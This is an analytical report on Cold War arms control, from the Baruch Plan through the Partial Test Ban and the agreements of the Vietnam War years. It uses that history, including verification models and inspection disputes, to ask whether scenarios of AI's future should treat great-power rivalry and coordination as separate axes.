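# Arms control between rival great powers, and whether AI scenarios should separate rivalry from coordination

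## What rivalry, coordination and a scenario axis are

Arms control is military cooperation between states that might fight each other, meant to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. The United States and the Soviet Union began to discuss limits on atomic weapons in 1946 and signed a series of agreements from 1963 onward. Russia took over the Soviet side of those agreements after 1991. In November 2023 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to set up government talks on artificial intelligence (AI), and the first took place in May 2024.

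That record matters to anyone writing scenarios of the future of AI, who has to decide how hostile the great powers will be and whether they will agree on any limits. These may be two questions or only one. If hostile powers never reach agreements and friendly powers always do, the answer to the first question also answers the second.

Rival powers can coordinate when relations are tense and coordinate less when relations improve. In May 1972, while American forces were still fighting a Soviet ally in Vietnam, Washington and Moscow signed the first limits on their long-range missiles, together with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against such missiles. The Arms Control Association's *Fifty Years Ago, the First Strategic Arms Limitation Agreements Were Concluded* describes the negotiations as taking place amid "severe tensions". In December 2001, with relations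 warming, the United States announced that it would leave the ABM Treaty. President George W. Bush (2001), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, said that he and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, had agreed that the withdrawal would not undermine the new relationship between their countries. Wade Boese reported for the Arms Control Association that Putin called the decision mistaken but no danger to that relationship.

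### Rivalry and tension

Colaresi, Rasler and Thompson, in *Strategic Rivalries in World Politics*, define a strategic rivalry as a relationship in which decision-makers have singled out another state as both a competitor and an enemy that poses an actual or potential military threat. France and Germany were not rivals in this sense after 1955, because they still competed for leadership in Europe but no longer saw each other as a danger to their security. Israel and Lebanon are not rivals either, because Israeli leaders have felt threatened by activity on Lebanese soil but have not regarded the Lebanese state as much of a competitor. The United States and the Soviet Union plainly met both conditions.

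Rivalries last for decades, and their intensity varies. Colaresi and colleagues sketch four (Peru and Ecuador, Greece and Turkey, India and Pakistan, the two Koreas) and find that spells of cooperation interrupted the conflict in each. Tension is the intensity of a rivalry at a given moment, and a thaw is a period in which tension falls while the rivalry continues. Washington and Moscow were rivals continuously from 1946 to 1991, so rivalry alone cannot explain why they signed a treaty in one year and failed to sign one in another. Tension did change from year to year, and one can compare its rises and falls with the record of agreements.

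Some definitions of rivalry would settle in advance whether rivals can coordinate. *Strategic Rivalries*, an article published by the US Army War College, prefers a definition on which rivals see their relationship as more adversarial than cooperative, can challenge each other, and have recurring disputes that could turn military. Under the first condition, every agreement two states sign makes them a little less like rivals, so rivalry and coordination will seem to exclude each other whatever the history contains. Scholars have not agreed on a single concept, and *Perceptions of Rivalry* lists whether rivalry requires military conflict among the open questions. A definition based on competition and perceived threat is safer here because it leaves open what agreements rivals may sign.

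Judgements of tension can be circular in the same way. Someone who takes the 1972 signing as proof that relations were relaxed can no longer use 1972 to find out whether tense powers sign treaties. The evidence for tension has to come from other sources, such as crises, wars fought through allies, military alerts, arms spending and what leaders said about each other.

The dates of a rivalry can also be disputed. *What is Strategic Rivalry?* (Echevarria, 2026) dates the American rivalry with Moscow from the end of the Second World War to the Soviet collapse in 1991, and has it resume after 2007. By that dating, the two countries were not rivals when the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty. Others might call the years between a long thaw in the rivalry, since each side kept large nuclear forces able to strike the other. The comparison requires only that tension was low, which is true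 on either view.

### Why enemies would cooperate

The definition of arms control given above comes from Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) credits with the most widely used formulation. It classifies agreements by their purpose, so a hotline can qualify as well as a cap on missiles, and an agreement need not reduce weapons. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman uses this very broad definition to count about 225 agreements since 1713, including the Treaty of Versailles, which the victors of the First World War imposed on Germany. Imposed terms are little evidence of whether rivals coordinate, so the agreements that matter here are those between great powers when neither could dictate terms to the other.

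Schelling had set out the underlying argument a year earlier, in an essay that *Daedalus* reprinted as Schelling (2005), *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*. He argues that a Soviet gain is not necessarily an American loss, because both would lose in a nuclear war, and that the two enemies therefore share several interests. Both want to avoid being drawn into a war by a false alarm, a loss of control or a third party. Each may also save money if neither builds things that would cancel each other out.

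The interest he develops furthest concerns surprise attack. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, explains the danger when whichever side strikes first gains a large advantage by destroying the other's missiles on the ground. A peaceful government that comes to think war is likely then has a reason to attack, because it believes the alternative is being attacked, not peace. Its preparations alarm the other side, which prepares in turn, so two states that both prefer peace can end up at war. Each would therefore benefit from giving up some of its capacity for surprise attack if the other does the same.

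None of this requires trust. Schelling thought that pretending to trust might even get in the way, by making it harder for the two sides to say plainly what they feared from each other. He notes that ancient despots exchanged hostages while hating one another. Jervis points out that even hardened cold warriors allowed that the superpowers might have something to negotiate about, but Schelling and Halperin made a stronger claim. They found a common interest in military policy itself, where most people saw the sharpest conflict. Their argument implies, though they don't say so directly, that enemies have the most to gain from arms control. Britain and France have no reason to bargain over surprise attack, because neither expects one from the other.

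A shared gain does not by itself produce an agreement, however. Vaynman's count of 225 agreements in three centuries is only somewhat higher than the number of wars between states in that time. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, describes how each government weighs the benefit of a deal against its wish for the best possible terms, and how a government that seems eager invites the other to demand concessions on unrelated disputes. Jervis also questions the theory's assumption that the two sides are interchangeable, both cautious and afraid. If one is aggressive, they still share some interests, because neither wants all-out nuclear war, but fewer agreements serve both.

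### Four steps of coordination

Coordination is agreed restraint or joint risk management between states. It comes in degrees, and the table ranks four.

| Step | What the states agree to | How each side knows the other is keeping to it |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | Officials meet to discuss weapons or risks and promise nothing further | Nothing to check |
| Risk-reduction measures | A hotline, advance notice of missile launches, rules of conduct for ships and aircraft; no limit on weapons | Mostly visible in use |
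| Binding limits | A legal cap or ban on weapons, or on an activity such as testing | Each side's own satellites and sensors, sometimes with data the other supplies |
| Binding limits with inspection | The same, with a right to send inspectors | The means above, and people on the ground |

The ranking measures how much the parties have committed to, not how much good the commitment does. A hotline that stops one false alarm from becoming a war does more good than a cap set above what either side wanted to build. Talks rank lowest partly because they are weak evidence of coordination. *The Purposes of Arms Control* points out that scholars and commentators often cite negotiations as evidence that states are becoming more cooperative, although governments also negotiate to gain a military advantage, for example by seeking limits that constrain the other side more.

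Two kinds of restraint fit the scale badly. A public but legally non-binding promise to limit weapons falls somewhere between a risk-reduction measure and a binding limit. Tacit restraint, where each side holds back as long as the other does, has no step on the scale. Schelling thought it might be the more typical kind, and his examples from 1960 include unwritten traffic rules for patrolling bombers and the habit of not jamming each other's military communications. It is hard to tell from the outside whether a government is holding back in exchange for something or never wanted the weapon.

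### Verification

The two upper steps differ in verification, the means by which one side checks that the other keeps an agreement. Verification matters because both sides may be better off if both hold back, but each would be better off still if it cheated in secret, and a state that holds back while its enemy builds may suffer badly for it. Monitoring makes the victim more likely to discover a violation early enough to respond, and it may also deter the violation.

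A state can do some of this without help through national technical means, which are the satellites, seismometers and other instruments it uses to watch another state from outside its territory. It can count missile silos in satellite photographs and detect an underground nuclear explosion with a seismometer thousands of kilometres away. Neither instrument can show what is inside a factory or how many warheads are on a particular missile, so inspectors have to check these in person.

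Vaynman explains that inspection takes money and staff and, more seriously, that inspectors may learn things the agreement does not cover that would be useful in a war. She quotes George Shultz, the American secretary of state, who told colleagues in 1988 that they would have to weigh the intrusiveness of the inspections they asked for against the effect on their own security. A state may not notice cheating until late if there is too little monitoring, and may expose its own forces if there is too much. Either can leave it worse off than having no agreement, so two rivals may want the same limit and still find no version both can accept.

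### Scenario axes and three senses of "independent"

A scenario axis is an uncertain factor, with two or more end states, that planners use to divide possible futures into groups. A common method is to cross two axes in a grid. Crossing rivalry with coordination gives four combinations: rivalry without coordination, rivalry with coordination, good relations with coordination, and good relations without coordination.

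The method works only if all four corners describe futures that could happen. If rivals never coordinated and friendly powers always did, two corners would be impossible, and a single merged axis could run from rivalry without coordination to good relations with coordination. A planner who used the full grid would then waste half the effort on impossible futures. Merging two factors that can vary separately is a worse mistake, because the planner will never prepare for the corners that the merged axis omits. The cases of 1972 and 2001 appear to belong in those corners.

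States on good terms often have no arms treaty because they don't need one. Vaynman notes that where states expect their interests to align, restraint can exist informally and without monitoring. The lack of a treaty between friendly states therefore doesn't show that coordination failed. Cases in which powers on good terms lost an agreement they had, or failed to get one they wanted, are better examples for the corner with good relations and no coordination.

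People usually decide whether two factors should have separate axes by asking whether the factors are "independent". That word has three meanings, and the answer depends on which one is meant.

The statistical meaning is that tension and coordination are uncorrelated, so agreements are as frequent when tension is high as when it is low. This can be written P(C | H) = P(C | L), where C stands for coordination, H for high tension and L for low tension. For example, if the powers reached agreements in five of ten tense periods and five of ten relaxed ones, the correlation would be zero.

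The second meaning is free combination, which requires only that every pairing can occur. If the invented record instead had agreements in two of the ten tense periods and eight of the ten relaxed ones, the correlation would be strong (−0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1), but all four corners would still have cases. A grid of scenarios needs at least free combination. The planner can then use the correlation to judge which corners are more probable, but it is no reason to remove any of them. One sound case is enough to show that a combination can occur, whereas the lack of a case in a short record is much weaker evidence that it cannot.

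Causal independence, the third meaning, means that neither factor influences the other. Two factors can be uncorrelated even when one influences the other. If high tension makes leaders want agreements more but also makes agreements harder to reach, the two effects may cancel out. Factors that don't influence each other can also be correlated because something else affects both. Jervis, writing as the Cold War wound down, credited that period's progress in arms control largely to internal change in the Soviet Union, which had altered the whole range of its foreign policy. On that account, the internal change was a cause of both the thaw and the treaties.

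### Two opposed expectations

Rivalry might be expected to prevent coordination, making arms control "impossible when needed and not necessary when possible", as Sibylle Bauer sums up the strategist Colin Gray's paradox. It might instead be expected to create demand for coordination, because only states that fear each other need to prevent a war with each other.

Gray's paradox implies that rivalry and coordination can share one axis. Schelling and Halperin's argument implies that many periods will combine rivalry with coordination, and perhaps that the friendliest periods will produce few treaties. In reply to the paradox, *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* argues that pursuing restraint can itself improve political relations. If so, some of the good relations that seem to have made agreements possible were partly the result of earlier agreements, and the order of events within a period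 matters as much as the totals.

For each period from 1946 to 2026, this report therefore examines how tense relations were, which step of coordination the powers reached or gave up, and why.

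## From the Baruch Plan to the Partial Test Ban, 1946–1963

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up on certain conditions. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy, proposed an international authority that would control all potentially dangerous atomic work and inspect the rest. No government would be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. Once the controls were working, the Americans would stop making bombs and dispose of those they had. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed before controls began, and it refused to give up the veto.

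Each government had proposed a sequence of steps in which the other took the early risk. The Baruch Plan would have let foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union while only the United States had the bomb. The Soviet plan would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check what Soviet laboratories were doing. Neither side gave way, and *Arms Control Agreements* recounts that the great powers then turned to partial measures.

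*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) draws on a 1951 CIA report about a possible agreement to count and verify all armed forces. The agency's analysts reasoned that the more freely inspectors could move, the less the Soviet Union could hide, but the more it would learn about American secrets. They expected Soviet inspectors to learn a great deal about atomic research. American inspectors would gain more from chance observations of the economy and the state of the armed forces, because Soviet society was so closed.

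Relations had improved by 1955. Stalin was dead, the fighting in Korea had stopped, and in July the American, Soviet, British and French leaders met in Geneva. The thaw produced no arms agreement. Evangelista, in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, finds that the two sides were close to agreeing on the main points of a disarmament treaty by May 1955, but that the American government, judging by its declassified documents, did not want one. He concludes that the situation was not a Prisoners' Dilemma, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual arming but each is tempted to cheat. Strategies for escaping that dilemma, such as copying the other side's last move, are little use when one government prefers to have no agreement.

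At Geneva on 21 July President Eisenhower proposed what became known as Open Skies. Each country would let the other photograph its territory from the air, so that both could see no attack was coming. The Soviet Union definitively rejected the idea on 4 August, and CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) classes the proposal as an immediate failure. Soviet officials said the flights would be used for spying, and they had a point, since a closed country gives up more secrecy than an open one when both are photographed. Coe and Vaynman report that Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted at home, confident that Moscow would refuse and take the blame.

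### The moratorium of 1958

Nuclear testing was a narrower subject than disarmament, and the public cared about it. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. The American Bravo test of 1954 yielded 15 megatons, when its designers had expected eight. Its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and contributed to one member's death. Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, called that year for a "standstill" in testing, according to a commentary from the Institute for National Strategic Studies.

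Eisenhower's officials disagreed about whether to stop nuclear testing. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and the Pentagon held that tests kept the United States ahead. Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, worried about how the country looked abroad, and Eisenhower told Strauss in August 1958 that the commission's position offered nothing but an endless arms race. A scientific panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had already given a military argument for a ban, which was that the United States would probably be ahead in nearly all weight classes of weapon by the end of 1958 and a ban would preserve that advantage.

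On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. The three governments first sent scientists to Geneva to ask whether anyone could verify a ban. This Conference of Experts studied detection by air samples, sound waves, seismic waves and electromagnetic signals. It concluded that a network of 170 control posts could pick up explosions in the air as small as one kiloton, and nine out of ten underground explosions of five kilotons or more. The scientists did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified sending inspectors.

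On 22 August, the day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to halt tests for one year. All three powers hurried through a last round of tests, and negotiations on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October. The moratorium that followed was a set of parallel promises without a treaty, so it ranks with non-binding pledges on the scale of coordination, below a binding limit.

American underground tests that autumn upset the talks almost at once. They suggested that the Soviet Union had many more small earthquakes than the experts had thought, and that seismographs would have much more trouble telling earthquakes from explosions. When the Americans announced this in January 1959, the Soviet delegation refused to discuss it and insisted on keeping to the experts' report. The Soviets were right to doubt the numbers, because the Air Force office that produced them had greatly overestimated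 how often small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union. The office's work was so secret that a review did not find the error for several years, and in the meantime the error gave the Americans a reason to ask for more inspections than they needed.

The two governments also disagreed about what inspectors were for. Eisenhower saw them partly as a way to get qualified observers into a closed country. The Soviet government saw them as spies, and at first demanded what amounted to a veto over each visit. In April 1959 Eisenhower proposed getting round the dispute by banning only atmospheric tests. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, rejected this in favour of a complete ban, but in May he dropped the idea of voting on each visit and suggested a fixed yearly number, which he said need not be large.

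By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had agreed to ban all tests except small underground ones, with a moratorium on those. They left the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium to a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory. The summit failed, and the talks in Geneva continued with little prospect of success.

Khrushchev ended the moratorium on 1 September 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin and under pressure from his own military. Two days later Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed that all three governments stop atmospheric tests immediately, relying on their existing instruments to detect violations. The Soviet Union carried out the second test of its new series the next day, according to a chronology reproduced by ICAAD, an advocacy group that keeps an archive of nuclear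 documents. Kennedy resumed underground tests in mid-September and atmospheric tests the following spring. The two superpowers exploded more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. The Berlin crisis contributed to the resumption of testing, which in turn added to the tension over the city.

### The Antarctic exception

The one treaty with inspectors from these years was the Antarctic Treaty, which twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed in December 1959. It bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent and lets each original party send observers to any station there at any time. A treaty with inspections is the highest step on the scale of coordination, and the two powers reached it while they were deadlocked over inspections in Geneva and still at odds over Berlin.

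Coe and Vaynman argue that because Soviet officials accepted inspectors in Antarctica, they cannot have refused them in the Soviet Union out of principle, ideology or unfamiliarity. Inspectors in Antarctica would not be on Soviet soil, and there were no missile bases nearby for them to notice. The example is limited, though, because neither power had weapons on the continent. The treaty only had to keep weapons out, which is easier than removing them.

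### Twenty inspections, or seven, or three

Once Khrushchev had proposed a fixed quota of inspections, the comprehensive ban depended on agreeing how many to allow each year. American officials discussed 100 a year in June 1959. The figure fell to 20 in the early 1960s, based on the view that inspectors should sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a press report from April 1963, shows how far the Western demand had fallen by then.

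| Period | American or joint Western figure, per year | Soviet figure, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1959 | 100, in an internal discussion | No number given, but not large |
| Early 1960s | 20 | Usually 3 |
| Late 1961 | 20 | None |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7, with Kennedy willing to consider 6 or 5 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | Reportedly 30 spread over seven years, or just over 4 | Khrushchev hinted at withdrawing the offer |

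The West made nearly all the concessions. By April 1963 the two sides were about two visits a year apart, and it is hard to believe that a government's security depended on two visits. Besides the quota, the Americans wanted agreement on how inspections would work, such as how sites would be chosen and how far the teams could roam, but the negotiators never settled this. Khrushchev objected to having foreign inspectors in the country at all. He wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered that the Soviet Union was "in a relatively weak position". After the talks broke down, he told the British ambassador that the scientists who favoured inspection were trying to bring in spies.

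### From Cuba to Moscow

The Cuban missile crisis came during this bargaining. In October 1962 the United States found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war before Khrushchev withdrew them. Messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive, so in June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the hotline. It was meant only to reduce the risk of war and did not require either side to open anything to inspection by the other.

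The test ban moved more slowly. Khrushchev sent Kennedy suggestions on 19 December 1962, and Kennedy replied on 28 December that he hoped they would start the two leaders "down the road to an agreement". The two sides then failed to agree on a quota of on-site inspections, and until late spring Khrushchev also refused to consider a ban that left out underground tests. Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev kept writing to one another in secret. On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy called for a reduction of Cold War tension and a new effort on the test ban. He announced talks in Moscow and promised that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any American president since Roosevelt.

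The Moscow talks lasted less than two weeks in July. W. Averell Harriman negotiated for the United States and Lord Hailsham for Britain. Khrushchev wanted to link the ban to a non-aggression pact between the two alliances, but the Western envoys gave the pact only token support and concentrated on a treaty covering the atmosphere, outer space and the seas. The three governments signed it on 5 August.

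Kennedy still needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty. In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff had insisted that superiority required energetic testing "in all environments", and their opposition in the hearings could have defeated it. They agreed to support the treaty after the White House accepted their conditions, which covered future testing and better national means of monitoring. The Senate approved it on 24 September by 80 votes to 19.

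### What the ban left out

Leaving underground tests out of the ban removed the dispute over inspectors. An explosion in the air spreads radioactive debris that a distant aircraft can collect, and it sends sound and electromagnetic signals across borders. Outside the country, an underground explosion may be detectable only as a tremor, which can look like an earthquake. The Americans thought they needed on-site inspectors only for underground tests. The three governments therefore banned only the tests they could check by national technical means.

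The three signatories, which had held those 231 atmospheric tests in six years, held none after August 1963. France and China refused to sign. France conducted 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s, and China conducted 22 more after its first explosion in October 1964. The superpowers moved their tests underground, where over the following decades each exploded more weapons than it ever had in the open air. Burr and Montford therefore call the treaty a success for public health but a failure as a check on the arms race, which it furthered by making underground tests routine.

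The Partial Test Ban let both sides keep testing underground, so it is weaker evidence of restraint than a treaty that stopped them from doing what they most wanted to do. It was still a binding limit, because atmospheric tests were cheaper than underground ones and both militaries had pressed hard to be allowed to hold them.

### When a deal can do without inspectors

Coe and Vaynman offer a general account of why agreements take this shape. They model two states in dispute. One, the arming state, could build a new weapon. The other, the monitoring state, can offer it better terms in the dispute if it refrains. In each round the arming state decides whether to work on the weapon in secret. If the weapon appears, or the monitoring state detects the work, the deal ends and the two states do what they would have done without it, which may be an arms race or a war.

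A deal without inspectors can hold if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

where

- δ is the weight a state puts on the next round compared with this one, between 0 and 1;
- λ is the probability that one round of secret work produces the weapon;
- τ is the probability that the monitoring state, using only its own means, detects a round of work that has not yet succeeded;
- S is the surplus, the total value the two states gain from having the deal, which is also the most the monitoring state can offer for compliance;
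- k is what a round of secret work costs;
- G is the arming state's gain, meaning how much better off it would be with the new weapon than if the deal collapsed before it had one.

The right-hand side is the expected gain from cheating for one round, minus the cost k. The work succeeds with probability λ and yields G in the next round. The left-hand side is the expected punishment, which is the arming state's loss of the surplus S if the deal ends. The deal ends if the work succeeds, because everyone then sees the weapon, or if the work fails and the monitoring state notices, which has probability τ(1 − λ).

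With the invented values δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, k = 0.1, S = 1 and G = 4, the right-hand side is −0.1 + 0.72 = 0.62, and the left-hand side is 0.18 + 0.72τ. The deal holds if τ is at least 0.44/0.72, or about 0.61, so the monitoring state must catch cheating in roughly three out of five rounds in which it occurs.

| Surplus S | Gain from arming G | Lowest detection rate τ that sustains a deal |
|---|---|---|
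| 1 | 4 | 0.61 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.86 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 0.49 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 0.66 |

More intense rivalry can raise both S and G. It can raise S by making an arms race costlier and a war more likely, which strengthens the common interest in avoiding them that Schelling and Halperin emphasised. It can raise G by making a secret military advantage more valuable. In the fourth row of the table, both have risen and a deal is easier to sustain than at the start. In the fifth, G has risen further and a deal is harder to sustain. A rise in tension is therefore not enough to predict whether a deal will become easier or harder to sustain.

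If τ is too low, the arming state can let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman show that this would always rescue the deal if inspectors saw only what they came to see. But inspectors also pick up military secrets. The arming state must therefore be open enough that cheating isn't too tempting, but not so open that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Inspections can't work if no level of openness meets both conditions.

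The underground tests fit this description well. A 1963 paper for the American arms control agency judged that Moscow mainly worried that inspectors' access to its territory would reveal targets for a strike on its forces. Khrushchev's remark about weakness suggests the same concern. The American dispute over the treaty can be read as a disagreement about G and τ. The Joint Chiefs thought secret Soviet tests could change the balance. Bethe thought further improvements in small weapons were not critical. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, thought unrestricted testing was riskier than some undetected cheating.

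The model depends on the true detection rate, but the negotiators acted on their beliefs, and mistaken earthquake estimates led the Americans to set the minimum number of visits too high. With better estimates in 1959, they might have asked for fewer, though it is far from clear that Khrushchev would have accepted even the smaller number.

A single treaty cannot test the theory, so Coe and Vaynman compare pairs of later negotiations. The superpowers failed to agree on a freeze of their missile forces in 1964, but by 1972 they had agreed to limit missile launchers, which satellites could by then count without help. Talks on intermediate-range missiles failed in 1980–83, when the Americans demanded inspections at any time and place. They succeeded in 1987 with a narrower scheme, which included a sensor at one Soviet factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing details of the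 others.

The second pair is more convincing because the two rounds concerned the same missiles, and records from both governments show officials rethinking what inspectors would reveal. The comparison between 1964 and 1972 is weaker because a freeze in 1964 would also have locked the Soviet Union into having fewer weapons, as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote. Better satellites may have been necessary for the later agreement without being the reason Moscow wanted it.

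### Why 1963

The dispute over inspections explains why the ban was partial, but not why it came in 1963. In 1959, 1961 and 1962, the Americans had proposed a ban that left out underground tests, and in September 1961 they were ready to verify an atmospheric ban with existing instruments. Moscow refused each time, so the main change by 1963 was in the Soviet position.

The most familiar explanation is fear after the Cuban missile crisis. Not Even Past's *Crises as Catalysts* presents the hotline and the treaty as products of the crisis, reached while the rivalry persisted. The leaders' letters partly support this. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) wrote that perhaps only those responsible for nuclear weapons fully understood what their use would do. In April 1963, he and Macmillan sent a joint letter, printed in U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From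 the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963), reminding Khrushchev that both had promised in October to make renewed efforts on disarmament.

Fear after the Cuban missile crisis seems to explain the hotline, since the crisis had exposed the danger of slow messages. It explains the test ban less well. The test ban talks were already four years old when the crisis came. Afterwards Khrushchev returned to his earlier offer of two or three inspections, then refused a partial ban for another seven months. If fear had been enough, it should have worked sooner. Other crises had also hurt the prospects for a ban. The U-2 affair ended the hopes of 1960, and the testing moratorium ended against the background of the Berlin crisis. Cuba may have differed because the confrontation was over, and a government that has just stepped back from war can make concessions that would have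 looked like weakness earlier.

Hopmann and Smith (1977), in *An Application of a Richardson Process Model*, studied the test ban talks statistically. They applied four versions of Lewis Fry Richardson's arms race equations to behaviour at the negotiating table. In Richardson's equations, each side's build-up depends on its rival's weapons, the burden of its own, and its underlying grievances. In all four versions, and for both countries, the other side's most recent behaviour explained a country's own behaviour better than any other factor.

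This is some evidence that the talks had a momentum of their own, but it does not show that outside events had no effect on them. If a crisis makes one delegation harsher and the other answers in kind, the two will appear to be reacting to each other even though outside tension set off the exchange. The negotiation over the inspection quota also shows little reciprocity. The Western figure fell in stages from 20 to about four, while the Soviet figure went from three to none and back to three.

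The thaw of mid-1963 fits the timing of the treaty much better than fear does. Within weeks of Kennedy's speech, the two sides had agreed to talks and turned their attention to the partial ban. Soviet propaganda, which had hardened between March and May, became more restrained from June. But much of the evidence for a thaw in June 1963 is the test ban diplomacy itself. The speech announced the Moscow talks, and the secret letters that preceded it were partly about the ban, so using the thaw to explain the treaty would be largely circular.

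The change of method may also have helped. *The Role of Process in Arms Control Negotiations* argues that formal talks, involving many agencies and face-to-face bargaining between delegations, tend to prevent compromise even where political and technical conditions would allow it. Years of formal sessions in Geneva had failed, whereas private letters and a short visit by two senior envoys succeeded. But the envoys had a much easier treaty to negotiate, which explains part of the difference.

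American officials wanted a ban largely to hinder the Chinese bomb, or at least to isolate Beijing if it went ahead, and some considered joint military action with Moscow. The Soviet Union had its own reasons for wanting a ban. As early as 1958, State Department analysts suggested that it would help Moscow resist Chinese requests for nuclear weapons. It might also hinder a West German bomb, which worried Soviet leaders more than a Chinese one. By July 1963 China and the Soviet Union were quarreling openly. While Harriman was in Moscow, a Chinese delegation led by Deng Xiaoping was also there, attacking Soviet policy. Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted the treaty to show that China was the country refusing to cooperate.

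Unlike the others, this explanation accounts for why Khrushchev settled for a partial ban he had rejected for four years. A partial ban was a poor substitute if he wanted to end all testing, but it would embarrass Beijing nearly as well as a complete ban, without inspectors. But the evidence for this motive comes largely from Harriman, who had instructions to look for it. When Harriman hinted at joint action against the Chinese programme, Khrushchev did not respond, and he argued that China would become more restrained once it had the bomb.

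The quarrel with China probably did most to change the Soviet answer, and the Cuban missile crisis had made both leaders more willing to seek an agreement. But these causes all arrived within ten months, and one treaty is not enough evidence to separate their effects. If the quarrel also gave Khrushchev a reason to seek calmer relations with Washington, it helped produce both the thaw and the treaty, and the two would have coincided in 1963 even if neither had caused the other.

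## Strategic arms limits during the Vietnam War and détente, 1964–1980

The United States and the Soviet Union were able to reach agreements even when relations were tense. They made several during the Vietnam War, including the missile limits of 1972. The United States sent combat troops to South Vietnam in March 1965 and had more than half a million soldiers there by 1968. The Soviet Union armed North Vietnam, where Soviet anti-aircraft missiles shot down American planes.

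*Politics over Promise* (Miller 1984) lists the arms control treaties of the period, and those from 1967 to 1972 were all concluded during the Vietnam War. Miller notes that by 1984 the United States had not signed and ratified a major arms control treaty in more than ten years. He is not impressed by the number of treaties on the list, because several kept weapons out of places where no one had put any, such as outer space and the seabed, or banned weapons that no one much wanted to use.

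### Three agreements of the war years

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which Washington and Moscow signed on 1 July 1968, bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them and states with nuclear weapons from handing them over. The superpowers had begun to take the spread of nuclear weapons seriously after China's first nuclear test in October 1964. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) reports that Robert McNamara thought as many as seven countries besides West Germany might build a bomb in the near term.

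West Germany was the main difficulty. Washington had planned a fleet of missile ships with crews from several NATO countries, partly to give the Germans a role in nuclear operations, and Moscow objected. The two sides settled this in the second half of 1966, while American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam. The Americans quietly dropped the plan and gave West Germany a permanent seat on a NATO committee for nuclear planning. The Soviet Union stopped asking for the treaty to bar the United States from training allied forces to deliver American weapons in wartime.

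Cameron argues that the superpowers cooperated because both wanted to preserve their joint dominance. More nuclear powers would have meant more countries able to resist pressure from either of them, and more regional wars that could draw them in. The text of the NPT supports him. It required international inspections only for states without the bomb, and the nuclear powers promised to "pursue" negotiations on disarmament, not to conclude any. The NPT is strong evidence that rivals can act together against a danger from third parties, but much weaker evidence that they will restrain themselves for each other's benefit. India, Pakistan, Israel, Brazil and South Africa refused to sign, and France and China held out for decades.

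The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, restricted the superpowers themselves. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons and requires members to destroy those they have. It has no inspections, but a member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where both superpowers had a veto. The United States had already renounced the weapons on its own in 1969, so the ban required it to give up little.

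Miller gives biological weapons as his example of a weapon that nobody had much incentive to use. He was wrong about the Soviet Union, which was secretly building an enormous programme, as Coe and Vaynman mention in the appendix to their study. Their model predicts such secret building when nobody can monitor a ban. Governments later tried and failed to add a verification protocol to the ban.

The third agreement, on incidents at sea, grew out of years in which American and Soviet warships shadowed, blocked and occasionally collided with each other. The two governments signed it in Moscow on 25 May 1972, 17 days after the American navy had mined a harbour with Soviet ships in it. Captains were to stop simulating attacks on the other side's ships, signal their intentions and keep clear of formations, and naval officers would meet every year to review complaints. This was a risk-reduction measure,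 since neither navy gave up any ships.

### From the cancelled announcement to the Moscow summit

President Lyndon Johnson wanted a limit on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems from the mid-1960s. He was already paying for the Vietnam War and his social programmes, and he feared that conservatives would punish him if he did not build defences while Moscow did. According to the U.S. State Department, Soviet leaders delayed the talks by linking them to settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East.

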